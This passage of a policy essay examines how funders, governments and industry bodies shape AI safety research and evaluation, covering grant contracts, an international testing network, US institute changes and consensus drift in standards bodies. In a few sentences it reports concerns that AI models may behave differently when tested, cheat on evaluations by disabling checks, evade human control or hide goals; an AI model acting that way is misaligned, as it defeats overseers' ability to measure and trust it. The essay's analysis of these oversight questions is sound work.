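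The relaunched lab may also filter out projects before review. The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Call for Proposals* requires every proposal to have a lead researcher from each side, and offers help finding a partner. An MIT professor cannot apply if nobody at IBM is interested in the question. IBM's management doesn't necessarily control this filter, because the professor needs only one willing IBM scientist, and more than 200 IBM researchers took part in the first lab. But a scientist might hesitate to join a study that could embarrass IBM, even if no manager objects.

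### Money, models and the right to change a project

The winners then sign a contract. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes AISI, publishes its standard agreement for the Alignment Project grants it funds. DSIT may change the scope of the funded activities or the size of the grant by giving reasonable written notice, but the recipient may not change the activities. DSIT reviews each project monthly, and after a review it can cut the grant or redefine the targets the researchers must meet. Either side can end the agreement without giving a reason, with 30 working days' notice.

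Suppose a team plans to test two ways of monitoring AI agents and finds after four months that a third looks more promising. The team needs the department's written consent to switch. If the department prefers the third method and the team doesn't, the department can order the change, and the team can accept it or end the grant. Public funders have to account for taxpayers' money, and the department might not use these powers. But applicants can't remove them from the agreement, which AISI's *How to apply* says is "not subject to negotiation".

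Other public funders share control differently. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of the Project's backers, also forbids recipients to change a project without consent. But under its standard terms, ARIA needs the recipient's agreement to make its own changes, and the recipient may not unreasonably refuse. This gives a university at least a limited veto, though ARIA may use different terms for the Alignment Project.

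The timing of payments affects who can take part. The department normally pays each month's costs after the month ends. A £450,000 project, about the Project's average, costs £37,500 a month if it lasts a year. The recipient has up to ten working days after the month ends to submit its claim, and the department has 30 days to pay once it approves the claim. The recipient could therefore spend more than £90,000 before the first payment arrives, which a small nonprofit might not be able to absorb as a large university can. AISI may agree to one advance payment in exceptional circumstances.

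The Project also offers computing and credits for using AI models through their developers' online services. Neither includes unreleased models or usage records, which only developers can provide. OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often find it difficult to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. It particularly values conceptual and theoretical work by outsiders. Many of the 60 funded projects are of this kind, in subjects including mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

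There is a good case for this division of labour, since theorists may find ideas that companies would miss. But outsiders who mostly do theory can't check what companies say about their own models.

### Owning and publishing the results

Under the department's agreement, the recipient owns whatever it produces, but the government gets a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use the results and to let others use them. So the recipient can't keep a useful safety method from the government or charge the government for using it.

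The agreement has no clause that lets the department review or delay a paper, and it counts publishing results as a legitimate expense. It forbids recipients to disclose the department's confidential information without consent, which could matter if AISI shares unpublished test results with a team. The department can also stop or reclaim a grant if one of the recipient's employees brings it "into disrepute". An official could try to use this clause to punish a team for an embarrassing paper, though it would be simpler to use the department's right to end the grant without a reason. Neither power lets the department block publication.

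Those protections cover only grants the department funds. AISI warns on its application page that other funders may issue different terms, but it links only to the department's agreement, so applicants cannot tell from the page whether Anthropic or Amazon would want to see a paper before publication.

MIT and IBM agreed in 2017 to own their joint lab's intellectual property together, with an option for IBM to use what the lab developed, according to CIOL. Both said they hoped to publish the research. The lab's 2026 call for proposals covers budgets, staffing and final reports but has no rule on ownership or review before publication. A company that wants a patent has a reason to ask researchers to delay publication, because many countries don't grant patents on inventions that have already been published.

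The first lab produced more than 1,500 peer-reviewed articles and 61 patent disclosures, according to the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*. Industry members put 54 of its innovations to use. The lab produced about 24 articles for every patent disclosure, so IBM was not holding back most of the work. The totals can't show whether IBM asked for changes to a few sensitive papers, or whether researchers avoided writing such papers.

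### Renewal

When AISI announced the first 60 grants in February 2026, it said applications for another round would open that summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* page said, without giving a reason, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

The change matters most for the newcomers AISI had set out to attract. A mathematician who spends a year learning about alignment needs some prospect of a second grant, or at least of a job in the field. The 41 shortlisted teams that missed out had also spent weeks revising their proposals, and AISI had told applicants they could reapply in later rounds. AISI may well fund some of them in another way. If it doesn't, they will lose their chance even though no one decided their research wasn't worth doing.

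IBM made a much longer commitment, and when the lab relaunched in 2026, MIT's provost looked forward to ten more years. But each project in the new lab lasts one year, with a budget of $150,000 to $300,000, so researchers must reapply to continue a longer study. The lab asks applicants to list the outcomes of any earlier awards it gave them, such as papers, patents and presentations, so those who spent their year on a hard question and got no clear answer will have little to report.

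### The case for formal university vetoes

Universities can also refuse. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that universities already hold vetoes when they accept military funding, sign partnerships with defence firms, and decide how to publish or license their work. Universities usually leave these choices to individual researchers, who risk their careers and funding if they refuse. Many of the people involved can see the danger of a harmful use, but none of them has both the authority and the duty to stop it.

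Sahoo and colleagues want universities to set up committees that can block the transfer or deployment of research. A committee could act only if it found a credible risk from a list fixed in advance, such as military use, surveillance of marginalised groups or violations of international law. Researchers could appeal, and the university would protect anyone who refused to take part. People the technology might harm would have as much power on the committee as the technical experts.

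The paper leaves the limits of this veto unclear. It says the veto should cover transfer and deployment but not inquiry or publication. But it also suggests that institutions could delay publication while they assess risks, and that affected communities should be able to block projects. A committee with those powers would control research as well as its use. It could stop a dangerous weapons project, but it might also stop work that safety researchers need, such as a study of whether AI models help people build weapons.

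A more practical objection is that academics who refuse money bear the cost while their rivals take it. Sahoo and colleagues accept this, and their appendix includes a simple model of it. Each institution chooses a level of restraint, r, from 0 for none to 1 for full restraint. If s is the average restraint of its competitors, its payoff is:

0.8(1 − r)s + 0.3r − 0.6r²

The first part is the advantage a less restrained institution gains when its competitors hold back, the second is the reputation an institution earns from restraint, and the third is what it loses through restraint. The three numbers are illustrative, not measured. An institution does best by choosing r = (0.3 − 0.8s) ÷ 1.2, so it holds back less when its competitors hold back more. If every institution reasons this way, they all settle at r = 0.15.

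Suppose one of ten universities adopts a veto so strict that its restraint is 1. The table compares this with no veto, and with an agreement in which all ten choose the level that maximizes their joint payoff.

| | Restraint at the first university | Restraint at each of the other nine | Payoff to the first university | Payoff to each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
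| One university adopts a strict veto | 1 | 0.11 | −0.30 | 0.17 |
| All ten agree on a common level | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

A university that refuses alone ends up worse off and its rivals gain, as the objection predicts. The rivals also relax their restraint a little, which cancels about two fifths of what the veto added. An agreement among all ten works better because each university gains. This supports the paper's argument that restraint has to be collective, and its proposal that funders and conferences should enforce the same conditions on everyone.

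But 0.39 is the most restraint the universities would choose for their own benefit. The payoff leaves out harm to the people military AI might hurt, and counting it could justify much more restraint. The model also assumes that a veto achieves its intended level of restraint, so it can't show whether a real committee would resist pressure from a large donor.

As with other vetoes, a university's refusal carries less weight if the sponsor can easily replace the university. The universities that most need protection from sponsors are likely to have the least leverage over them. If one university refused to sign the department's agreement, it would lose the grant, and the Alignment Project could offer the money to one of the 41 other shortlisted teams with little effect on the programme. MIT is in a stronger position with IBM because the lab can't exist without MIT.

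### One sponsor or several

A university with a single sponsor has no other funder to turn to if that sponsor objects. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that OpenAI committed $50 million in grants, computing and access to its models to a consortium of 15 institutions, including Harvard, Oxford and MIT. All of that support would end if OpenAI lost interest. The Alignment Project is a fund with other backers, who could continue it if OpenAI left. It would lose about a fifth of its money, enough for 12 average projects.

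Having several sponsors might protect a university in this way, but it could also limit research to what all of them tolerate. The outcome depends on the rule for approving projects. Suppose each of five sponsors independently likes 80% of proposals. Only 33% of proposals pass if every sponsor must approve them, while nearly all pass if one sponsor's approval is enough.

On a sensitive subject, each of the five sponsors might accept only 10% of proposals. If their reasons for refusing are again unrelated, 41% of proposals will have at least one willing sponsor. If all five object to the same proposals for the same reason, only 10% will, and adding a sixth sponsor like them won't help. So a university gains little from having many sponsors unless they have different interests.

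The Alignment Project seems closer to the rule that one willing sponsor is enough. Under its guidance, certain funders will accept applications from companies, which suggests that a project can go ahead with some backers' money when others would not fund it. Its backers are also more varied than those of a company consortium, since they include three governments' safety institutes and several charities. But they are not all independent of one another, since Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic.

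LawZero's grant is a small sign that the mix helps. The nonprofit is building a system with a component trained to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception and hidden goals. Several of the Project's backers sell AI agents, so they have less commercial reason to want such a system. But one grant among 60 can't show how the Project would treat a study that directly criticised a backer.

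A university can't always add a second sponsor to offset the first one's influence. Under the department's agreement, a recipient must report any outside contribution to the project before accepting it, and the department may refuse the contribution at its sole discretion. The department could use this power to keep a company from buying influence over a publicly funded study, or to turn away a charity whose money would have made the researchers less dependent on the government.

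## What governments can agree on and what a host government can change alone

The British department that funds the Alignment Project can change the terms of a grant without the researchers' consent. NAAIMES is the network whose ten members agreed the July 2026 testing guide. No one in it, including the British department, has similar power over another country's institute. The network is not based on a treaty and cannot order a member or an AI company to do anything.

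### How the network works

The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US AI Safety Institute as chair. They planned to cooperate on research, testing and guidance, and to include countries with less technical capacity.

The institutes' most practical joint work has been testing the same models. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, so no developer had to grant them access. In 2025, members tested models in ten languages and then tested AI agents. These exercises help the institutes learn why two competent teams get different scores for the same model. The score can rise, for example, if one team words a question more clearly or lets the model reason for longer.

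The members were therefore working together on agents a year before they published a guide that didn't cover agents. It seems more likely that they left agents out because the methods were unsettled than because a member refused to address the subject.

The UK became the network's coordinator in December 2025. The UK government described the role as helping to shape the network's work and mentioned no authority over the other members. The UK can still influence the network's texts, because AISI took the lead on the guide.

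### From eight agreed points to a guide

Of the eight points of agreement that AISI listed in February 2026, five became detailed advice in the July guide and three did not.

| Agreed in February | Advice in the July guide |
|---|---|
| Set clear objectives | Define the ability to be measured before choosing a test |
| Make evaluations transparent and repeatable | Keep full logs, with the model version and all settings |
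| Fit the model's settings to the purpose | Adjust prompts on one set of questions and report scores on another |
| Check quality | Read transcripts for errors and cheating |
| Make results valid | Justify the choice of test and report uncertainty |
| Report each evaluation separately | None |
| Make the main findings easy to understand | None |
| Consider different languages and cultures | None |

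The advice on adjusting prompts shows how specific the members could be. Evaluators usually try several ways of asking a question, because a badly worded prompt can hide what a model can do. But if they choose the prompt that does best on the same questions they report, the result partly reflects luck. As a starting point, NAAIMES recommends using a few questions for exploration, 70–80% for adjusting the prompts, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. With 200 questions, the split might be 4, 150 and 46. Evaluators should not look at the last group until they have finished adjusting the prompts. Governments would probably have no political reason to object to this.

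Two of the three missing points are about writing reports. Members had already failed to agree on how flexible report templates should be, and they left the interpretation of results out of the guide. The lack of advice on languages is more surprising, since members had run a joint test on that subject. The drafters may have cut the advice to keep the guide short, or a member may have resisted it.

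### Whether open questions get round a veto

In February the members also published five questions they had not settled. Under consensus, disagreement normally leads to a vague compromise or to silence. Members can put a subject on record by publishing a question without agreeing on the answer, so a member that would block every answer does not necessarily keep the subject off the agenda.

In a body of ten, agreeing on answers could be much harder than agreeing on questions. Suppose each member is 95% likely to accept a question and 80% likely to accept a particular answer to it, and that members decide independently. All ten will then accept about 60% of questions but only 11% of answers. A network that published only agreed answers would leave out most of the subjects its members were willing to discuss.

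Individual institutes can then answer the questions themselves. As AISI describes it, the French institute's paper on limited resources advises evaluators to work out what decision a test will inform, and what result would change that decision, before spending money on it. Canada's paper, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, lists a contribution to the series from the EU AI Office's Safety Unit that AISI's July summary did not mention. So at least four of the ten members have contributed under their own names.

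One member's answer does not become the network's, though. In the same month that AISI announced the French paper, NAAIMES still described what to prioritise with limited resources as an open question in the guide. Members had also not settled whether evaluations should use risk models. The guide doesn't announce an answer, but it suggests drawing on "threat models", a similar idea, when a benchmark measures the ability of interest only indirectly. Perhaps the members found it easier to accept the idea as one useful source of evidence than as a general rule.

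Members must still agree to publish each question, which limits this way around the veto. All five questions are about how to test and report, and none is about what should happen when a model does badly, such as whether its developer should delay the release. AISI says the questions came out of discussions between members and the AI industry. Neither group had much reason to raise that issue in a forum on measurement.

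### Retreat or common ground

The network's new name refers to measurement, evaluation and science, and no longer to safety. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlights the omission in its title. The UK government attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* presents the change as a response to the growing importance of scientific methods.

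The timing suggests political pressure. In February 2025, the United States and Britain both declined to sign a declaration on responsible AI at a summit in Paris. Days later, according to Fortune (2025), Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on bias or AI-driven disinformation. The United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name in June. In December, the American institute hosted the meeting that confirmed the network's new name, and Britain became the network's coordinator.

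Several other members kept the word "safety" in the names of their institutes. Canada and Singapore still have AI safety institutes, and Australia contributed to the July guide through its own, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). It seems unlikely that these governments turned against the word only when they met as a group. The guide's instructions use it only in the names of organisations and the titles of other documents.

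However, the advice from NAAIMES still covers much of what safety researchers care about, and a safety institute under the old name could have published it. NAAIMES warns that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and asks evaluators to report any signs of this. It also asks them to look for models that cheat, for example by finding the answers online or disabling the checks on their work.

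Measurement also suits governments that disagree about why they are cooperating. NIST says the American centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. Britain's AI minister said the purpose was to build trust. Both governments can use a sound method for testing a model without accepting each other's reasons.

On present evidence, pressure probably explains why the word was dropped better than it explains what the guide says. Drafts and correspondence from before the San Diego meeting would be the best test. If they showed that American or British officials asked for the new name and others objected, that would point to pressure. If technical staff at several institutes had proposed it, the official explanation would be much stronger.

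Without those papers, the evidence will have to come from the network's next publications. A guide to testing agents that covered how well they complete tasks, but not whether they evade human control, would look like a retreat, especially if members were publishing work on evasion separately. If the network went on to cover safeguards and models' tendency to misbehave, the change would look more like a sensible choice about what to do first. Joint results for named commercial models would be even better evidence against a retreat, because they could embarrass a company or its government in a way that advice on methods cannot.

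NAAIMES warns in the guide that automated grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily and away from what they want to know. Governments in the network may similarly choose subjects because nobody objects to them, and neglect the ones they want to know about.

### What Washington changed alone

The other nine members had no say in what the United States did with its institute. Axios (2025) reported in February that the Trump administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was new. The administration had also not invited the staff to the Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

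In June 2025 the Commerce Department, NIST's parent department, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked it to develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards. It was also told to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to ensure that the United States dominates international AI standards, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. The article concludes that CAISI was interested in capturing the network rather than collaborating with it.

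CAISI's later work only partly fits that conclusion. The network's guide relies heavily on an American document, which could be a sign of attempted capture. But the guide also cites a paper by CAISI and AISI on analysing test logs, and NIST's work on how AI agents cheat in evaluations. These are useful to evaluators anywhere, and the other members could have left them out.

By late 2026, a weak American centre may have been a bigger problem for the network than a domineering one. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that CAISI's director resigned in July after three months and that the head of NIST took over temporarily. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny division that still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It had also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation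 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

| | February 2025 | From June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI | CAISSI |
| Situation | Probationary staff at risk of dismissal | New mission: security, voluntary standards and US interests | No permanent leader and no new research published |

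These changes can slow the network even if the United States never objects to a proposal. If the American centre publishes nothing, members will have less to build on than they had for the first guide, and those with fewer staff may have to wait for Britain's institute or another large one to do the work. A delegate who needs informal approval from the White House may also take longer to agree to a text, or avoid subjects that could cause trouble at home.

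A host government has good reasons to keep control of its own institute. Voters can hold the administration responsible for how it spends public money, but they can't hold a network of foreign officials responsible. The other members keep the same freedom, so Britain could end its institute's work on bias without asking the United States.

### Rewriting a consortium through its contracts

The United States had even more control over a domestic body. In 2023 NIST announced an AI Safety Institute Consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that would help develop ways to measure AI safety. It grew from about 200 members to about 280. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that the agency shared no public record of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST did publish some announcements, such as *U.S. AI Safety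 Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, which reported that members had met to review 2024 and discuss research priorities for 2025.

A new administration took office soon after those priorities were set. Smith (2025), drawing on a report in *Wired*, writes that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's partners. It told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias" to support human flourishing and economic competitiveness. The previous agreement had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in models' output.

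In May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The consortium would now focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promote the use of American AI. Existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment to their agreements.

NIST could do this because each organisation has its own contract with the agency. A member can refuse to sign the amendment to its contract, but it cannot stop NIST from changing the programme for everyone else. If 40 of the 280 members refused, NIST could carry on with 240 and admit new applicants. In a body that works by consensus, a single objection would have blocked the change. The members' main protection is that NIST wants their expertise, data and models. A few leading AI developers might therefore have some bargaining power, but one university among dozens would have very little.

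NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, explains how members can correct errors in the amendment, such as a misspelled name or the wrong lead researcher. It gives no procedure for proposing different terms.

The amendment also limits what members may say in public about the consortium. They can use a prescribed paragraph, which describes the work as a new measurement science and states that NIST does not endorse any product. NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" if members go further. Members may repost NIST's published material, but must send NIST drafts of opinion articles and other outside pieces for clearance.

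These limits are partly ordinary caution, because a company might otherwise advertise its membership as proof that its product is safe. But they also cover criticism. A university that thought NIST had dropped an important subject could not use its inside knowledge to tell the public without first sending the text to NIST. Members' disagreements may also go unrecorded in a consensus body, but here the host can prevent members from recording them.

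The new programme still includes some safety work. NIST is restarting a group on chemical and biological security, and another group will study the risks and impacts of AI. Bias is still covered, but in a group that works with an intelligence research agency to make language models reliable enough for analysts. Red teaming and synthetic content had their own groups in 2024 but no longer do. NIST expected work to resume "in earnest" in August 2026, more than two years after the consortium began, and the delay may have mattered to members as much as the change of subject.

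### Experts, ministers and open statements

The Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France had promoted, divided power differently when it began in 2020. A council of member governments set its direction, while experts from universities, companies and civil society worked in groups on responsible AI, data, jobs and innovation. The experts' reports carried a notice that they did not necessarily represent the members' views, so a government could let a report appear without endorsing it. NAAIMES allows the same for individual institutes' answers to its open questions.

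The governments kept control of the organisation itself. In July 2024 they agreed to merge it with the AI work of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation that already provided its secretariat. The combined partnership had 44 members and a single community of experts. It gained the OECD's staff and reach, but the experts moved closer to an organisation whose formal decisions normally require all member governments to agree.

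Governments that want to say more than such a body would accept can write a statement and invite others to sign it. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission did this before a UN meeting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they call for mandatory testing before models are deployed, enough access for independent evaluators, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also say UN members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

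A government that disliked this text could refuse to sign it but could not block it, which helps explain why it goes so much further than the network's guide. The drafters may still have softened it to attract signatures, since "explore creating" commits nobody to create anything. A more serious weakness, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) points out, is that neither the United States nor China signed, and most of the leading models come from those two countries.

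A second statement followed in Paris on 9 November. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments. By the next day nine had signed, including Britain and Japan, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). By then the drafters had also added verification to the subjects that needed urgent results. Companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed. The declaration names the risk of losing control of AI systems. It also recognises that NAAIMES can help make evaluation methods and results comparable between countries, but gives the network no money or powers.

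| Member of NAAIMES | On the September call's list of 21 September | On the Paris Declaration's list of 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | No |
| France | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No |
| South Korea | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| United States | No | No |

Eight of the network's ten members had signed at least one of the two statements, but only Canada had signed both, and others may have signed since. These eight governments were willing to sign more than a guide on measurement, though not necessarily the same text. This makes it less likely that the network avoids the word "safety" because its members have lost interest in the subject.

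The Paris signatories also promised to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository. In February, the network had left open how flexible report templates should be. If Britain, Canada, France and Japan now settle on a format with the companies that signed, the other six members will have to decide whether to use a format whose design they could not veto.

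## Whether consensus weakens what shared bodies produce

Eight members of NAAIMES signed statements in late 2026 that went well beyond the testing guide they had agreed on as a group. This fits the claim that consensus makes shared work drift towards what the least willing member will accept, and Underdal's law gives a reason to expect such drift. But a network that specialises in measurement would publish advice on measurement even if no member had objected to anything else. To distinguish drift from specialisation, someone has to define drift in advance and then count cases of it.

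### Five signs and their innocent explanations

Drift should leave traces in a body's drafts, publications and timetable. Each of these five signs can also have an ordinary cause.

| Sign of drift | What to count | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Topics disappear | Subjects in a draft or work plan that are missing from the final text | Another organisation covers them better |
| Duties become options | Provisions that change from "must" to "should" or "may" | The science is too young for a fixed rule |
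| Work takes longer | Months from first draft to publication | The subjects have become harder |
| Members promise more alone | Provisions that are weaker than members' own policies | The joint text is for organisations that have no policy yet |
| Safe output grows | Publications that no member had a reason to oppose | Newcomers need basic guidance first |

Outsiders can also check the innocent explanations. If a body dropped a topic because another organisation covers it better, that organisation should have published something about it. If members wrote "may" because the science was young, their own policies should be just as tentative, and the wording should become firmer as the tests improve. Cautious wording can be right at first, while tests are unreliable. If a test wrongly flags half of all harmless models, a rule against releasing flagged models would keep many harmless ones off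 the market.

To tell whether consensus weakens what a body produces, it is better to follow each provision and topic separately than to compare shares. Suppose a draft contains 20 provisions, of which 12 are duties. The share of duties falls from 60% to 30% if members turn six of the duties into options, but it falls just as far if they keep all 12 and add 20 new options. The share of papers on disputed subjects can mislead in the same way. If a body used to publish four papers a year on disputed subjects and six on easy ones, and now publishes four and sixteen, the disputed share has fallen from 40% to 20% only because the body publishes more papers on easy subjects.

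Comparing a joint text with members' own policies also needs care, because members may promise less jointly than they do alone even if they agree on the substance. Suppose five companies already test their models at strictness levels of 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9. A joint standard of 3 would fit the theory that the least willing member sets the limit. A joint standard of 1 would be weaker than what every company already does, so one company's reluctance to test more could not explain it. The companies might instead want to stay free to change their minds, since each can revise its own policy whenever it likes but, under consensus, needs everyone else's agreement to revise a joint one.

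Roger Clarke scores the breadth of 22 sets of AI principles, including the Partnership on AI's and Google's from 2018, by counting how many of 50 common principles each one reflects at least modestly. The same count could show whether a body dropped topics from one version to the next. But a firm duty and a passing mention earn the same point, so a body could weaken all its duties without lowering its score.

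### Why internet standards slowed down

The best evidence on delay comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose committees write many of the technical standards for communication over the internet. The committees work by "rough consensus", which lets them proceed despite a few objections, as long as they have considered those objections. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe examined why the IETF became slower at producing standards between 1993 and 2003, as the internet changed from a largely academic network into a commercial one.

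Simcoe's explanation was conflict over who would gain. If two designs work equally well but one matches a product that a company already sells, choosing that design spares the company the cost of a redesign. Its competitors would still have to pay for one, so they have a reason to keep arguing. Simcoe measured how much commercial interest a committee attracted by the share of its participants who came from companies rather than universities and similar organisations, and called this share the "suit-to-beard ratio".

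IETF committees also publish documents that are not standards, such as background information, and companies have less to lose from these. Simcoe compared the two kinds of document and found that a larger share of company participants was associated with longer delays for standards relative to the other documents. If harder technology or a backlog among editors had caused the delays, both kinds should have slowed down.

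Suppose the average time to produce a standard rose from 10 months to 22, while the average for a background document rose from 8 months to 12. General causes would then account for about 4 of the 12 extra months, and conflict over the standards could account for the other 8. This subtraction is the basic idea behind Simcoe's comparison, though the figures here are invented.

The comparison does not rule out other explanations. Companies choose which committees to join, and may choose those with the most valuable and difficult problems. A slow standard can also be good, because members may spend the extra months finding mistakes.

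The IETF's 1996 procedures helped expose vague wording by requiring at least two independent teams to build versions that worked together before a specification could advance from "proposed standard" to "draft standard". If two teams read a vague sentence differently, their programs failed to communicate, and the committee learned that it had to rewrite the sentence. Members of NAAIMES get some of the same benefit when several institutes test the same model and compare their scores.

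Agreement can also help a technology spread. In *Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard-Setting Organizations* (2008), Marc Rysman and Simcoe studied patents that companies had disclosed to bodies like the IETF. These patents received far more citations from later patents than similar patents did, and kept receiving them for longer. Part of the difference must come from the bodies choosing technology that was already good. But disclosure itself was associated with more citations, which suggests that the process may also have made the technology more important. Patent citations are only an indirect measure of use, though, and they can't show whether a single company's design would have spread just as far.

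### What governments cut from a climate summary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) offers a more direct test, because outsiders can compare its text before and after governments approve it. Scientists write each long report and draft a short summary for policymakers. Delegates from member governments then approve the summary sentence by sentence, by consensus.

In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve a summary about ways to limit climate change. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014) that they deleted almost 75% of the text on that subject, including nearly all the explanations and examples under the main headings. In more than one case, they cut sentences or examples because only one or two countries objected.

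Governments also removed material that grouped countries by income, as David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi recount in *Getting Serious About Categorizing Countries* (2014). Such groupings draw attention to how rapidly emissions have grown in some middle-income countries. Those countries were then negotiating a new climate agreement and had reason to worry that others would use the figures to demand more from them.

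These cuts are strong evidence of drift. A draft existed, the changes were made in meetings where any government could hold up approval, and a participant recorded why passages were cut. The usual innocent explanations are not very convincing. International cooperation was within the panel's remit, and reviewers had already spent years commenting on the science. Lack of space is a weak explanation for cutting three quarters of one subject, because *A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries* (Mach and colleagues, 2016) found that approval generally made the panel's summaries longer.

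Not every deletion favoured politics over science. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha argue in *Political Implications of Data Presentation* (2014) that the way such data are presented has political consequences. Sorting countries by present income, for instance, gives a different impression of responsibility from sorting them by past emissions, so a delegate could object to either choice without disputing the numbers.

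The panel's long report still contained the deleted material, because governments accept that report without editing it line by line, but a minister who read only the summary would have missed it. Governments also find it harder to dismiss the science later if they have approved every sentence of the summary. Scientists working alone could have kept the missing three quarters, but some governments might then have ignored the whole document.

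### Forty initiatives on human rights

For decades, companies have set standards with campaign groups, and sometimes with governments, on matters such as factory conditions and mining. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), by the US nonprofit MSI Integrity, reviews 40 of these multi-stakeholder initiatives. It concludes that they had not effectively protected human rights or held companies to account. Many had adopted narrow or weak standards that overlooked the causes of abuse, and there was little evidence that the people they were meant to protect had benefited.

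Consensus may not be the main cause of weak standards. Only about five of the 40 initiatives (13%) had people from affected communities on their governing bodies. If the people who want the strictest rules have no seat, a majority vote could produce weak standards too. The initiatives also used different decision rules and worked in different industries, so isolating the effect of consensus would require comparing initiatives that were alike except in how they made decisions.

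MSI Integrity saw some value in multi-stakeholder initiatives as places where companies and their critics could learn from one another and build trust, but it worried more that governments and the public would mistake a weak private standard for a solution and put off making laws. Comparing drafts of a standard would not reveal this harm, because it could occur without any change to the text.

### A biosafety threshold and three companies' own rules

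The Frontier Model Forum's May 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds suits the same kind of test, because the Forum's members had written their own rules on the same danger. The three in force that month were Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The table compares them with the Forum's description of the brief in its annual report.

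| Provision | Forum's brief | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which ability matters | A "core" threshold for abilities in biology | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use weapons | Meaningfully helping novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Significantly helping people with few resources, so that they are much more able to cause mass casualties |
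| What happens at the threshold | The model "may require" further assessment, stronger safeguards or both | The company must strengthen its safeguards against misuse and theft | The company must have sufficient safeguards before release | A company body must accept a written safety case before general release |
| How to tell | Initial guidance on using evidence | Assume the model has crossed the threshold unless the company can show otherwise | Run repeatable tests and, where needed, deeper studies | Run early-warning tests designed to give an alert before the threshold |

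All three companies had accepted duties where the Forum's description uses only "may". On this provision, the brief shows two of the signs of drift, because it replaces a duty with an option and is weaker than members' own policies. It's hard to attribute this to a member without a policy, because Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had also published frameworks by then.

However, the annual report's one-sentence description may be vaguer than the brief itself. The Forum also meant the brief to record an emerging consensus and give initial guidance, and its members had already promised to act through their own frameworks. Companies outside the Forum that had no framework could still learn from the brief where the leading developers set their limits.

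Lawyers might also have recommended the weak verb, even if all six companies wanted a strong one, because a joint promise to hold back dangerous models carries more antitrust risk than six separate promises.

The companies' own rules were also less firm than they look in the table. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reserved the right to relax their requirements if a competitor went ahead without comparable safeguards. A joint duty would have made that less likely by binding competitors too. The missing "must" may therefore have mattered more than the comparison suggests, because without it each company's promise depended partly on what the others did.

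The other signs of drift are harder to find in the Forum's work on biology. It published three papers in six months: a classification of safety tests in December 2024, a scheme for reporting results in March 2025 and the thresholds brief in May. It also followed its early briefs on safety frameworks with longer technical reports, including one on third-party assessments. Developers have reasons to dislike these assessments, which can embarrass them and delay a release. They let the Forum write about them anyway, which suggests it didn't take up only comfortable subjects, though a report on how to do such assessments doesn't commit any developer to allowing one.

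### The Dumfries House Principles

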